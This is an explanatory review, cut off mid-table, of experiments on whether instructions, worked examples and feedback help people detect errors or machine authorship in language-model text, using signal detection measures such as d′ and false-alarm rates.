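# Does training help people find errors in machine-generated text?

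## Two kinds of detection, and how a training effect is measured

Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, write fluent text on almost any subject, and some of it is wrong. The last check is often a person, such as a teacher, editor, doctor or paid annotator, who reads the text and decides whether to accept it. These readers miss many mistakes, partly because of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough.

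Employers and researchers usually try to help readers catch more errors by training them, with a page of instructions, some worked examples, a practice session or a course on how AI goes wrong. It is hard to establish whether this works. Many of the experiments tested a related skill, recognising that a machine wrote a text. A reader who flags more errors after training may also be flagging more correct passages.

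### Who wrote it, and whether it is right

Authorship detection means judging whether a person or a machine wrote a text, whether or not it contains mistakes. Error detection means judging whether a text contains a mistake, or where the mistake is. A teacher reading an essay on the French Revolution is doing authorship detection when she judges whether a pupil or a chatbot wrote it. She is doing error detection when she notices that it dates the storming of the Bastille to 1798 instead of 1789. The two judgments are separate, because a pupil can get the date wrong and a chatbot can get it right.

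People can be good at recognising false statements and still be unable to tell whether a machine wrote them. Spitale, Biller-Andorno and Germani (2023), in *AI model GPT-3 (dis)informs us better than humans*, tested both skills in the same 697 people. The participants read tweets on subjects such as vaccines, climate change and the flat Earth, some written by Twitter users and others by GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020. They recognised about 89% of GPT-3's false tweets as false and 84% of its true ones as true. But they judged about 37% of GPT-3's tweets to be machine-written, and about 37% of the human tweets too. The researchers had told GPT-3 to write falsehoods on familiar topics, so the 89% doesn't show how well readers would spot a mistake in a technical answer.

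People vary widely in how well they detect machine authorship. *Is it Cake or is it AI?* (2026), a systematic review, lists an experiment in which master's students in teacher education sorted human from machine essays with 49.9% accuracy, about the same as chance. In *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*, Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025) found that the majority vote of five freelancers who often used language models for writing misjudged only 1 of 300 articles. The freelancers relied mostly on style, citing vocabulary in 53% of their explanations and sentence structure in 36%. The researchers did not study factual accuracy, because it did not seem to be a significant cue for these readers. Recognizing machine text by its frequent use of the word "testament" does not show a reader whether a passage is correct, and it does not help them notice a wrong date in plain prose.

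Recognising that a text is machine-generated may not make readers more careful about its content. Rządeczka, Wodziński and colleagues (2026), in *Intellectual Humility as a Cognitive Filter for AI-Generated Health Misinformation*, found no sign that it did among 99 Polish students, who each read one AI-written dialogue about exercise and mental health, either accurate or pseudoscientific. Students who realised that an AI was involved rated the dialogue's credibility at 4.11 out of 7 on average, and those who thought two humans were talking rated it at 4.18. The study could have missed a modest link, because the sample was small and there was only one dialogue of each type.

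In *All That's 'Human' Is Not Gold*, Clark, August and colleagues (2021) trained crowd workers to recognise text written by GPT-3. They remarked that such models err mostly in content, where a superficial read may not catch the errors. Gains or failures in training experiments like this one are evidence about authorship detection and bear on error detection only by analogy.

### Catch rate and false-alarm rate

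An experiment on error detection needs to report both the catch rate (the share of faulty items that a reader flags) and the false-alarm rate (the share of sound items that the reader wrongly flags). The catch rate is nearly worthless on its own, because a reader who flags every item has a catch rate of 100%.

A hypothetical grader marks 100 chatbot answers, 30 of them wrong. She then takes a training course and marks another 100, of which 30 are also wrong.

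| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers flagged | 12 of 30 | 18 of 30 |
| Sound answers flagged | 7 of 70 | 16 of 70 |
| Catch rate | 40% | 60% |
| False-alarm rate | 10% | 23% |

The grader's catch rate rose by half (third row), but her false alarms more than doubled, and she now gets 72 of the 100 answers right, down from 75. Another common shortcut, subtracting the false-alarm rate from the catch rate, gives 30 points before the course and 37 after, which is an improvement. So whether the course appears to have helped depends on which of these two reasonable-looking summaries is used.

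This is a concern in related research on images. *Generative AI Literacy Training Improves Intelligence Analysts' Discrimination* (Kamali, Gerstner and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment in which training raised accuracy on AI-generated faces by nearly 20 percentage points and lowered it on real faces by 5. The participants probably learned something, but some of the 20-point gain came from a greater readiness to call any face fake.

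### Sensitivity and threshold

Signal detection theory, which psychologists first applied to experiments on perception, separates the two. *Calculation of signal detection theory measures* (Stanislaw and Todorov, 1999) explains the theory and gives the formulas. Under this theory, every answer the grader reads arouses some suspicion. Wrong answers arouse more than sound ones on average, but suspicion varies within both kinds, so their distributions form two overlapping bell curves. She flags an answer when her suspicion passes a certain level, called her threshold.

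Her sensitivity, written d′ ("d prime"), is the distance between the peaks of the two curves, and it measures how well she separates faulty from sound items:

d′ = z(catch rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

The function z turns a proportion into a position on a bell curve. z(p) is the point below which a share p of the curve lies, counted in standard deviations from the middle. Half the curve lies below the middle, so z(50%) is 0; z(84%) is about 1 and z(16%) about −1. A d′ of 0 means that the reader cannot tell faulty from sound at all, and higher values mean a better separation. The threshold has its own measure:

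c = −½[z(catch rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

A reader with a c of 0 leans neither way, one with a positive c is reluctant to object, and one with a negative c objects readily.

For the grader before training, z(40%) is −0.253 and z(10%) is −1.282, so d′ = −0.253 + 1.282 = 1.03 and c = ½ × 1.535 = 0.77. After training, z(60%) is 0.253 and z(22.9%) is −0.744, so d′ = 0.253 + 0.744 = 1.00 and c = ½ × 0.491 = 0.25. Her sensitivity stayed about the same and her threshold dropped, so she flags more answers but is no better at telling wrong ones from sound ones. If she had caught the same 18 wrong answers while still flagging only 7 sound ones, d′ would have risen to about 1.5, and the course would have made her better at telling them apart.

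According to Stanislaw and Todorov's conversion, a reader with a d′ of 1, shown one faulty and one sound item side by side, would pick out the faulty one about 76% of the time, and a reader with a d′ of 2 would do so 92% of the time. In the authorship experiment in *Beyond pass or fail* (2026), people distinguishing human replies from GPT-5's reached a d′ of 0.77 in one task and 0.27 in another.

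A lower threshold can be a good outcome. If a missed error could hurt a patient and a needless check takes two minutes, the grader should flag more answers. But she hardly needs a course for that, because someone could just tell her to be stricter. According to Stanislaw and Todorov, radiologists were found to read the same X-ray differently partly because their thresholds differed. They were then told to go through all the images with a lax standard first and re-examine the suspicious ones with a strict standard. A low threshold is worse when errors are rare. If only 5 answers in 100 were wrong, the grader, at her rates after training, would flag 3 wrong answers and about 22 correct ones.

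d′ has weak spots of its own. It is independent of the threshold only if both curves are bell-shaped and equally wide, and Stanislaw and Todorov note that simple yes-or-no judgements cannot test this and that the equal-width assumption is often doubtful. When readers also say how sure they are, researchers can check. There is a practical snag as well: z is infinite at 0% and 100%, so a reader who finds all three errors in a short test has no usable score. One common repair adds half a flag to each count and one item to each total before the calculation. And small tests are noisy. For the invented grader, with her 100 answers, the standard error of d′ is roughly 0.3 by the usual approximation, so a moderate real gain in one person would be invisible. It takes many readers to see it.

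### What a fair test of training needs

The first requirement for measuring a training effect is an untrained control group, because people get better at a task by doing it and become warier once they know that someone is studying their mistakes. In *EduPanel*, Dong, Lin and Lee (2026) had 12 experts score teaching videos, then showed them an AI judge's scores and comments and let them revise. The experts' average error fell from 0.87 to 0.73 on a five-point scale. But no group revised its scores without the AI, and the researchers acknowledge that practice or growing familiarity with the scale could explain some of the gain. A training study that only compares people before and after training can't rule out these explanations either.

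The test items must be new, because a grader who sees the same answers twice may remember them. The new items must also be as hard as the old ones, or she will seem to have learned when the second batch was merely easier. Kamali and colleagues controlled for difficulty in their experiment with 32 intelligence analysts and AI-generated images. Half of the analysts judged set A before a 30-minute training and set B after it, and the other half did the reverse, so each set had scores from before and after training. Nobody judged a second set without training, however, so the design cannot separate the effect of the lesson from the effect of practice on the first 40 images. New items can also differ from the practice material in topic or in the model that wrote them. Such items test transfer, which is whether a trained skill works on material unlike that used in training, and this matters most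 to most employers.

A quiz given five minutes after a lesson can't show whether the effect lasts. That requires a retest some weeks later. Kamali and colleagues cite an evaluation of Facebook's tips for spotting false news. The tips improved Americans' ability to tell true from false headlines by 26.5%, but the improvement did not last.

Finally, researchers have to know where the errors are before anyone reads the text. Otherwise there is no catch rate to calculate.

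### Planted errors and natural ones

The simplest way to know which errors a text contains is to insert them on purpose. Every reader then faces the same planted errors, and an untouched version of the text can serve as the sound item. Researchers can also vary the size of an error to see how it affects detection. Dong and colleagues replaced some of their AI judge's scores with wrong ones. The experts caught 44% of these and objected to 10% of the AI's correct scores, which gives a d′ of roughly 1.1. They caught 29% of the false scores that were two points off, 41% at three points and 55% at four.

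That last pattern is also the method's weakness, because whoever plants the errors decides how hard they are to find, and so decides much of the result. Dong and colleagues planted 34 wrong scores and then discarded 8, where the experts' consensus was unclear or where recognising the error took knowledge from outside the video. This was sensible, since nobody should lose marks over a disputed item, but it removed the type of error that experts miss in ordinary work. One of the videos also contained a mistake that nobody had planted. The narrator placed the copying of DNA in the first stage of meiosis, when it happens before meiosis begins. The AI judge flagged this, but all 12 experts let it pass on their first viewing, and one commented that they lacked the knowledge to assess it. The comparison is loose, because the planted errors were wrong scores and this one was a false statement in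 a lesson, but a test built only from planted errors screened in this way would not have included it.

Planted errors can mislead in other ways. A sentence that a researcher has altered may not fit the text around it, whereas a model that makes a mistake tends to build the rest of its argument on it. Tests also contain far more errors than readers meet at work, and people who expect errors need less evidence to report one. If the supposedly sound text contains a real mistake that the researchers overlooked, a reader who finds it is marked as having raised a false alarm.

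Naturally occurring errors avoid that artificiality, since they are mistakes that models actually make. But someone, usually a panel of experts, has to establish whether each item is correct, and experts miss things and disagree. The 12 experts in Dong and colleagues' study agreed only moderately in their first round of scoring, with a Krippendorff's α of 0.38 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce). If the whole panel misses an error, it isn't counted, which makes the catch rate look better than it is. Natural errors work best when they can be checked without relying on the panel's opinion, such as by redoing a sum or looking up a source.

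### The formats of training

Short instructions tell readers what to look for, and worked examples show them a few solved cases before they start. Feedback training reveals the correct answer after each judgement, as *Humans can learn to detect AI-generated texts* (2025) did for one of its two groups. An error taxonomy, a fixed list of defined error types, teaches readers to name what is wrong. It usually comes with span annotation, in which readers mark the exact words that contain the error. In planted-error practice, readers look for mistakes deliberately put into a text. This best suits expert reviewers, such as those in a trial at the medical journal BMJ. Courses on AI failures explain in general terms how the systems typically go wrong, and some products show warnings during use.

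## Short instructions and worked examples before the task

The simplest way to train readers is to give them a page of advice or a few solved cases before the task. This takes minutes and needs no teacher, which suits the crowd workers whom researchers hire by the hundred to judge machine-generated text. *All That's 'Human' Is Not Gold* (2021), an experiment on this format that later papers keep citing, tested whether people could tell GPT-3's writing from human writing. GPT-3 is now outdated, but the paper compared three kinds of briefing on the same texts and reported enough figures to distinguish an improvement in readers' judgement from an increase in their suspicion.

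### The untrained baseline

Clark and colleagues first measured how well people did without training. They hired 780 workers through the online marketplace Amazon Mechanical Turk and assigned each one a genre (stories, local news or recipes) and a model (GPT-2 for half of the workers, its successor GPT-3 for the other half). Each worker read five passages of a little over 100 words, some written by people and some by the model, and rated each on a four-point scale from "definitely human-written" to "definitely machine-generated". The GPT-2 group identified the author correctly 57.9% of the time and the GPT-3 group 49.9%, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

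The GPT-3 group also called about two thirds of the passages human, although only half were. The researchers sorted the reasons in 150 of the group's comments and found that 47% concerned form (mostly grammar, spelling and style), 25% concerned content, and 28% were beliefs about what machines can do. One worker took a missing Oxford comma as a sign of a human author, since "a computer would know better". Another pointed out that the text discussed love, "which robots know nothing about".

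### Three briefings

The researchers then recruited 1,170 new workers, 130 for each combination of briefing and genre, and gave them the same texts.

The first briefing was a short written list that told workers to watch for repetition and for inaccurate or contradictory statements, and warned them that grammar, spelling and style could mislead. It cost nothing extra, but workers could easily skip it.

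The second briefing consisted of three practice texts. The worker guessed who had written each one, then saw the correct answer and a short explanation. In one practice story, a man sits in a place that is not a place and thinks without knowing what to think. The explanation was that the story was repetitive and did not progress.

The third briefing used the same practice texts but paired each with a text from the other source that had the same opening, and the worker had to pick the machine-generated one. This took the most reading, so the researchers paid $2.25 for the task instead of $1.25.

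Accuracy was 50% with no training, 52% after the instructions, 55% after the practice texts and 53% after the paired comparison. Only the practice texts led to a statistically significant gain over no training, and the effect was small (a Cohen's d of 0.25, or a quarter of a standard deviation). Their gains within individual genres were not significant, at 8.6 percentage points on stories, 6.2 on recipes and 1.9 on news. This is weak evidence of no effect, because each genre comparison had only a third of the workers and the researchers set a strict threshold to allow for running many tests.

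The study's design could bias the comparison between trained and untrained workers in either direction. The untrained workers came from the earlier study, so the researchers did not randomly assign people to training or no training at the same time. The trained groups also earned more, except for those who only read instructions.

### Better judgement or more suspicion

Clark and colleagues reported accuracy and recall, which here means the share of machine texts that workers recognised as such. They did not report how often workers accused a human author wrongly, but anyone can work it out. Half of the texts were machine-written, so accuracy is the average of two shares: the machine texts that workers recognised and the human texts that they left alone. Rearranging gives:

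false-alarm rate = 1 + recall − 2 × accuracy

Untrained workers wrongly labelled 40% of human-written stories as machine-generated (1 + 0.36 − 0.96 = 0.40), and workers who had seen the practice texts did so for 39% (1 + 0.53 − 1.14 = 0.39). The second group also recognised many more of the machine-generated stories, so they were better at telling the two kinds of story apart.

On news, by contrast, recall rose from 0.37 to 0.45 while the false-alarm rate rose from about 0.35 to 0.39, so much of the change came from workers being more ready to suspect a machine. The share of passages that workers called human gives a second estimate of the untrained false-alarm rate, 0.32, which would make the rise in false alarms on news larger. On recipes, recall rose from 0.34 to 0.51 and the false-alarm rate from 0.34 to 0.39.

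The table averages the three genres. The last two columns were calculated from the paper's rounded figures, so the second decimal of d′ is approximate.

| Briefing | Accuracy | Machine texts recognised | Human texts wrongly accused | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 36% | 36% | −0.02 |
| Instructions | 52% | 39% | 35% | 0.11 |
| Practice texts | 55% | 50% | 39% | 0.27 |
| Paired comparison | 53% | 50% | 44% | 0.15 |

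After the practice texts, readers' sensitivity (d′) rose from about zero to 0.27, and their threshold for calling a text machine-generated fell, with c going from about 0.36 to 0.14. A reader with a d′ of 0.27, shown a human text and a machine text side by side, would pick out the machine text about 58% of the time. The paired comparison is the clearest case of training increasing suspicion more than skill. It raised recall as much as the practice texts did, but more than half of that rise was matched by a rise in false accusations.

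Confidence rose more than accuracy. Untrained workers chose one of the two "definitely" ratings about half of the time. Workers who had seen the practice texts did so about 65% of the time, but they gave only five more correct answers per hundred.

### From form to content

The practice texts changed what workers paid attention to. In a second sample of 150 comments, this time from workers who had seen the practice texts, reasons about form fell from 47% to 33%, reasons about content rose from 25% to 50%, and beliefs about what machines can do fell from 28% to 18%. This was an improvement, since GPT-3's mistakes were mostly in content.

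Even so, workers hardly agreed with one another. Krippendorff's α never rose above 0.11 for any briefing in any genre. Content is a broad category, and workers drew opposite conclusions from it. One thought a long list of facts indicated a machine author, while another thought a machine could not have supplied such specific details. Three practice texts with a sentence of explanation each did not give workers a shared standard for weighing such clues. Low agreement is also expected when people perform close to chance, unless they share a bias.

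Workers who look at content are doing something closer to error detection, but nobody scored them on the errors they found. One worker correctly objected to a recipe that told the cook to bake on top of the stove. If a person had written that recipe, a worker who noticed the error and attributed the recipe to a machine would have been marked wrong.

Paying attention to content may not be enough to catch falsehoods either. Schlippe, Wölfel and Mabokela (2025), in *A Cross-Cultural Assessment of Human Ability to Detect LLM-Generated Fake News*, had OpenAI's GPT-4o write false versions of ten real South African news articles. They asked 89 untrained readers to rate all twenty articles from 1 (definitely fake) to 5 (definitely true). The South African readers relied more on what they knew about the subject, and readers from elsewhere relied more on grammar and structure. On the published averages,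 the South Africans gave the false articles about 3.5 and the true ones about 3.4, while the others gave them 3.2 and 2.9. Neither group rated the true articles higher. The South Africans did better on true news and worse on fake news because they had a lower threshold for believing any article. The study did not test training, and the two groups differed in more than their reading habits, but the results are a reason not to assume that readers who focus on content will find the errors.

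### Were three practice texts enough?

Clark and colleagues concluded that researchers should move away from small batches of judgements by barely trained crowd workers. They advised researchers who must use such workers to at least train them with examples, mainly to correct their expectations of what machines can write. They also suggested that evaluators with extended training might do better. They had tried a more demanding exercise, in which workers rewrote a machine text to make it more human, but fewer than 30% of the workers finished and more than half of the submissions had to be rejected.

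An obvious objection is that three practice texts are too few to test training at all. Yet the 55% figure has been cited as though it measured the limits of training. Schlippe and colleagues cited it as the modest result of guidelines, examples and comparisons. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026), a study of suspicion in Amazon book reviews, uses it as evidence of what training can do in general.

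Readers can do better than 55%. In the experiment by Russell and colleagues, five freelancers who had often used language models for writing individually recognised 92.7% of articles by GPT-4o and wrongly labelled 3.3% of the human articles as machine-written (d′ about 3.3). Four annotators with little such experience recognised 56.7% and wrongly labelled 52.5% (d′ about 0.1). The comparison included only nine people, and the skilled five had learned by using the models at work rather than from any lesson, but the results show that the texts contained differences a reader could learn to recognise.

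The best evidence that a longer briefing helps comes from *Real or Fake Text?* (Dugan, Ippolito and colleagues, 2022). Students from two sections of an artificial intelligence course played a game in which they read a ten-sentence passage one sentence at a time. Each passage began with human-written text and usually switched to a language model's text at some point. Players tried to stop at the first machine-written sentence, earning five points if they did and fewer if they stopped later. One section received basic instructions and a fixed amount of extra credit. The other received a detailed guide, with a list of typical model errors, annotated examples and common pitfalls, and earned credit in proportion to their scores.

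The section with the guide improved as it played more rounds (a correlation of 0.42 between rounds and score), and the other section did not (−0.06). Both sections saw the right answer after every round, so practice with answers was not enough on its own here. The same students got both the guide and the credit, so it is impossible to tell which made the difference. In the exit survey, having read the guide was the best predictor of a player's score. This suggests that the guide helped, but conscientious students are more likely both to read a guide and to play carefully. Most of the machine text came from GPT-2, which made cruder mistakes than later models.

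Authorship detection and error detection sometimes overlapped in the game. Players found machine-written recipes easier to spot than stories or news. Dugan and colleagues suggest that the ingredient list helped, since a step that adds cream is suspicious if the list has no cream. Players gave common-sense errors as their reason for 26% of the recipe choices, compared with 10% for both news and stories. A briefing that tells readers to check each step against a list trains them to find errors made by people or machines, but it works only when the text comes with something to check against.

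### Teaching crowd workers by example

Studies of crowd work on other tasks suggest when a few worked examples can be enough. Doroudi, Kamar and colleagues (2016), in *Toward a Learning Science for Complex Crowdsourcing Tasks*, trained workers to answer hard questions that usually took several web searches each. Workers completed two training tasks, or none, and then answered five test questions. Those without training got 48% of the test questions right, compared with 61% for workers who had read two expert solutions. Workers who had checked two solutions by other workers got 55% right, those who had done two extra questions got 54%, and those who had tried two questions and then seen the expert's solution got 51%.

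Heavy dropout complicates the comparison. Only about a quarter of the workers who had to solve questions as training reached a test question, and those who stayed were probably more motivated than average. This problem doesn't apply to the expert examples, which took little time. Of the workers who received them, 52% reached the test, almost the same as the 53% in the untrained group, so the 13-point gain is probably real. Some of it may be due to effort, since workers who had read the long expert solutions also spent more time on each question and wrote fuller accounts of their search.

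Workers who tried a task first and then saw the answer did poorly, which is odd because this training resembles the practice texts that did best in the GPT-3 experiment. Doroudi and colleagues suspected that these workers looked only at what they had got wrong and did not study the expert's method. The workers were indeed the least likely to repeat the common mistake of submitting a halfway result as the final answer, but they were no better at most other things.

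Checking other people's work is the training most like what a grader does, and it is much cheaper than hiring experts. In a second experiment, Doroudi and colleagues gave workers a short peer solution to check and then a long one, because longer solutions had seemed to teach more in the first experiment. These workers scored 59%, the same as workers who read expert examples. The paper's claim that peer work can beat expert examples rests on 34 workers who happened to get a medium-length solution and then a very long one, and who scored 69%. Doroudi and colleagues picked out this subset afterwards, so the result needs to be replicated before anyone relies on it. The experiment also didn't measure whether practice at checking made workers better at it, because the test consisted of more web searching tasks.

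In *Working in Pairs* (2018), workers gave better answers when they discussed a task with another worker. Their later solo work improved only if an expert gave feedback after the discussion and the new tasks were related. The researchers attributed this later improvement to the feedback rather than the discussion.

Two good examples can demonstrate how to search the web, but perhaps not how to judge whether a text is honest. In *Why is 'Chicago' deceptive?*, Lai, Liu and Tan (2020) ran a preregistered experiment in which 480 crowd workers tried to tell genuine hotel reviews from fake ones. People wrote all the reviews, and the fakes came from workers who had never stayed at the hotel. Some participants read guidelines drawn from research, such as that fake reviews contain more superlatives and say less about the room. Others went through ten examples, guessing first and then seeing the answer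 with the telling words highlighted. A sixth of the participants had no training.

Accuracy after any tutorial was about 60%. Only the guidelines and the randomly chosen examples improved accuracy significantly over no training, and examples that an algorithm had selected to cover the important patterns did no better than random ones. Ten examples therefore helped about as little as a list of rules. The workers rated the tutorials more highly than these small gains would suggest. Of those who had a tutorial, 74% called it useful, and about 90% did in the group that had both guidelines and examples.

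Interviews with 16 students before the main experiment gave some idea of what went wrong. Most of those who saw selected examples memorised suspicious words, including "Chicago", without understanding why they were suspicious. Those who had guidelines could remember only a couple and wanted to keep the list in view. When Lai and colleagues left the coloured highlights on during the test, accuracy rose to about 70%, though participants then had an algorithm's help.

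Some workers also don't read the training. In early trials of *Cicero* (2018), a system in which crowd workers argue over answers, many rushed through the rules and then worked inconsistently. The researchers switched to a quiz that explained each concept, gave feedback and screened out workers who failed. This is sensible, but it makes the effect of training hard to measure, because everyone who passes has been both taught and selected.

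### Newer models

It is hard to find controlled tests of whether a short briefing helps people spot errors in text from current models, or recognize that a machine wrote it. In *Can Humans Tell?* (2026), 1,054 untrained participants could not distinguish human news texts from the output of six language models, and text from small open models was as hard to identify as text from GPT-4o.

In the nearest recent test of a briefing, which used images, Kamali and colleagues trained intelligence analysts with a half-hour slide deck. The analysts classified 73% of pictures correctly before the training and 82% after it, according to Kellogg Insight's *To Spot AI Fakes, a Little Training Goes a Long Way*. That gain is larger than any briefing produced on GPT-3 text, but the lesson was longer, the trainees were professionals with a reason to pay attention, and practice may explain part of it. A similar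 slide deck might help much less with checking a chatbot's history essay, because a wrong date looks just like a right one, while a fake picture can contain visible flaws.

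## Practice with feedback after each judgement

In feedback training, readers judge a text, see the correct answer and go on to the next one. They learn for themselves which signs work, so the trainer doesn't have to know them in advance, as someone writing a page of advice would. The clearest results come from experiments on authorship detection. A few experiments came closer to error detection by giving people feedback on whether an AI's answers were right, and there people mostly learned how far to trust the AI.

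### How the answers teach

Suppose a reader believes that people write more readable prose than machines do. She sees two passages, one by a person and one by a machine, attributes the easier one to the person, and then learns that she was wrong. One result is weak evidence, because good and bad rules alike are sometimes right and sometimes wrong. But after six or seven pairs she has been wrong more often than right, so she drops the rule and tries another, perhaps that people mention particular places and things. If the answers support the new rule, she keeps it. She may do all this without being able to put either rule into words.

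A reader who starts out assuming that the easier of two passages was written by a person has no reason to give up that rule unless she is told the correct answers. In *Humans can learn to detect AI-generated texts*, Jiří Milička and colleagues asked Czech readers which of two passages was easier to read, and the readers chose the human passage only about 30% of the time. Anyone who always followed the rule would have been wrong on about 70% of the pairs.

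People need to make enough judgements with feedback to see a bad rule fail repeatedly. The GPT-3 experiment also gave answers for its three practice texts, but three answers are hardly enough to show that a rule is bad.

### An experiment with Czech readers

Milička and colleagues recruited 254 native Czech speakers, mostly students and volunteers from a university's participant pool. Each judged 17 pairs of passages of about 100 words, in genres ranging from fiction to blogs. To make each pair, the researchers gave GPT-4o the first 500 words of a human text, told it to continue in the same style, and paired part of its continuation with part of the real one. One group learned after every pair which passage was the machine's, and the other group saw its results only at the end.

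The group with feedback chose correctly 65.1% of the time and the group without it 55.4%. Every pair contained one passage of each kind, so readers could not improve their scores by becoming more suspicious of everything, and the difference therefore reflects sensitivity. For choices between two items, d′ is √2 × z(accuracy), which gives about 0.55 with feedback and 0.19 without. Readers who received feedback still got about a third of the pairs wrong.

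Only the group with feedback improved as it went along. Its odds of a correct answer, meaning the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong, rose by about 5.4% with each trial (0.053 in log-odds). For example, a reader with a 55% chance of getting the first pair right would have a 56% chance on the second pair, 65% on the ninth and 74% on the seventeenth. Her average over all 17 pairs would be about 65%, which matches the group's score. The real curve was much less smooth, since each point rests on only about 127 answers, and the researchers warn that the steep rise after the first pair may be noise. In the second half of the session, the group with feedback was consistently ahead.

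The researchers measured the style of every passage on eight scales to see which signs the readers used. Readers without feedback did better when the machine's passage was more static (heavy on nouns and light on verbs), more formal, more cohesive and more varied in topic than the human one. They seem to have expected a machine to write like an official document, which misled them when it didn't. None of these four differences significantly affected how well readers with feedback did.

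However, the evidence that they dropped these expectations is uneven. With feedback, the effect of static style shrank to about a quarter of its size, but the effect of formality hardly changed (−0.28 with feedback and −0.33 without) and just missed the usual cut-off for significance. The belief about readability weakened but did not disappear. The odds of a correct answer were higher when the reader found the human passage easier to read than when she found the machine's easier, nearly eight times as high without feedback and more than three times as high with it.

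### Being sure and being right

Readers also rated their confidence in each answer from 1 to 7. The two groups were about equally confident on average, at 4.2 with feedback and 4.3 without, but their confidence related differently to accuracy. Among readers without feedback, accuracy fell as confidence rose, and their most confident answers were right less than half the time, which is worse than chance. Following a false rule can produce this pattern, because readers feel surest about the passages that fit the rule best.

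Feedback removed this pattern. Readers who received it did best when they were most confident, although the upward trend was not quite significant (p = 0.086). The difference between the two groups' trends is fairly solid, at about three times its standard error. The evidence that feedback stopped people from being misled by their confidence is therefore stronger than the evidence that it made their confidence a reliable guide.

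This kind of learning, called calibration, could matter as much as the gain in accuracy. A teacher who suspects a pupil of using a chatbot will probably act only when she feels sure, and people who got no feedback were wrong most often when they felt sure. The short briefings for GPT-3 text, by contrast, raised workers' confidence much more than their accuracy.

### When feedback alone did nothing

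In Dugan and colleagues' game, all players saw the answer after each round, but only the class section with the detailed guide and score-based credit improved. Students in that section earned one point of credit for every 250 game points, up to two. Players averaged about two game points a round, so a typical student needed some 240 rounds for full credit. Students in the other section had to play for 30 minutes and received two points of extra credit whatever their score. The section that improved therefore had both a guide and a reason to play carefully and keep playing. To separate the effects of the guide and the credit, the researchers would have had to randomly assign students to four groups, with the guide, the credit, both or neither. They instead used two existing sections of a course, which may have differed in other ways.

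The link in the exit survey between reading the guide and scoring well doesn't establish that the guide helped. Students reported whether they had read it only after the game, when those who had done well may have been more willing to say they had prepared. The survey also linked reading the guide to the average score, which would be high for a student who was good from the first round and learned nothing.

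The result does not contradict the Czech experiment. Students who get the same credit whatever they do may not look closely at the answers. The answers were also harder to learn from, because players had to find one sentence among ten and had seen the passage only up to the point where they stopped.

Players also gave a reason whenever they called a sentence machine-written, and Dugan and colleagues calculated the average score for each reason. Players who said a sentence broke common sense, was irrelevant or contradicted an earlier sentence scored about 2.5 points out of 5, compared with 1.9 for those who found the text generic and 1.8 for those who pointed to bad grammar. Random play would have scored 1.3. With models of that generation, the most useful signs of machine authorship were often errors of content, so a player who learned from the answers would probably also have become better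 at spotting such errors. That benefit depends on the model making them often.

### Long exposure instead of training

The five freelancers whom Russell and colleagues studied did far better at authorship detection than the trained groups in these experiments, without any lesson or feedback. Exposure to AI may not explain the difference, because the Czech experiment found no link in either group between how often people used AI and how well they did.

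How people use chatbots may explain the difference. One of the four poor detectors in Russell and colleagues' study used ChatGPT, Gemini and Llama every day but worked in finance and operations. The good detectors mostly edited, proofread or wrote for a living. An editor who corrects a chatbot's draft reads its sentences closely and knows that a machine wrote them, so her work resembles feedback training with the answer given in advance. Someone who asks a chatbot for a spreadsheet formula gets no such practice. This explanation is plausible, but nobody has tested it.

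Selection also explains part of the result. Only one of the five people in the pilot study was an excellent detector. Russell and colleagues then recruited ten more freelancers with a similar background and gave them five difficult articles to judge. Five of the freelancers judged at least four articles correctly, and four of those five scored at least 90% on the full set of 60. So six of the ten experienced users failed to qualify. These four and the one from the pilot show how good people can become, which was what the researchers wanted to know, but they are weak evidence of what a year of using ChatGPT does for the average employee.

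People may judge text less accurately after reading a lot of it in one sitting. In *Can Humans Tell?*, accuracy rose over the first 15 to 20 judgements, then fatigue set in. But 1,054 people made only 2,318 judgements, about two each, so this pattern must come from the few who made many more. In *Eroding the Truth-Default* (2026), readers became worse at recognising fake news with long exposure, while their ability to recognise AI authorship stayed fairly stable. Judging truth seems to tire people more than judging authorship, perhaps because they have to think about each claim but can notice a familiar turn of phrase at a glance. Practice sessions in error detection should probably be short.

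### Signs that stop working

A reader who learns from one model's text learns that model's habits, and may then misjudge text from another model. One freelancer recognised 97% of GPT-4o's articles and never wrongly accused a human author of using AI. When the AI articles came from Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the same person recognised 80% of them and wrongly accused 30% of the human authors. This freelancer had never used Claude, did not know which words it favoured, and relied more than the others on a mental list of words that AI overuses. Three other freelancers who had never used Claude still recognised nearly all of its articles.

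Another freelancer recognised between 87% and 100% of the machine-generated articles in the first three rounds. The next articles came from o1-Pro, a later OpenAI model that used more contractions and slang. This freelancer took informality as a sign of a human author and recognised only 17% of o1-Pro's articles. When the researchers also told o1-Pro to avoid the signs that the freelancers had listed, the figure fell to zero. The other four freelancers still recognised at least 87% of these articles, so the majority vote remained correct.

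One round of feedback might have corrected the mistake about informality. Russell and colleagues did not test feedback, but they think it would help because the freelancers looked for different signs and could have learned from each other. A rule learned through feedback still holds only for text like the practice text, and the reader gets no warning when it stops holding.

Researchers have hardly tested whether trained readers keep their skill or can apply it to other models. The Czech experiment used one model and a single session. Dugan and colleagues ran another round of their game with GPT-3, but they compared scores between the models and did not check whether players who had learned on GPT-2 text kept their advantage. They found no significant difference between the models and thought they would need far more data to detect one.

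The only delayed retest among these experiments used pictures. In *From GAN-Based Models to GPT-5* (2026), 342 people took a second test five months after training on fake photographs of faces. Their accuracy had not declined significantly from their scores right after training in any of the 20 combinations of image generator, training material and format. The largest drop was from 76.3% to 69.0%. This is encouraging about memory, but visible flaws in a face may be easier to remember than habits of style, and the experiment did not test whether people could find a false statement in a fluent paragraph.

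### Feedback on whether an answer is right

The Czech readers learned nothing about errors from the feedback. The researchers had told GPT-4o that its text did not need to be factually correct, as long as the style fitted. If a reader had noticed a false statement in one of its passages, the feedback would have confirmed only that a machine wrote the passage, not that the statement was false.

Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) ran an experiment closer to error detection in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* Psychology students answered 30 questions on physics, probability, logic and general knowledge, and then discussed five of them with OpenAI's GPT-4.5. In the first four conversations, the researchers told the model to argue either for the correct answer every time or for the wrong one every time. In the fifth, it always argued for a wrong answer to the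 question that the student had got right with the most confidence. Only half of the students saw the correct answer after each conversation.

Every student who gave way in the fifth conversation had therefore accepted an error. The table shows how many did.

| The AI's first four answers | Students with feedback | Students without feedback |
|---|---|---|
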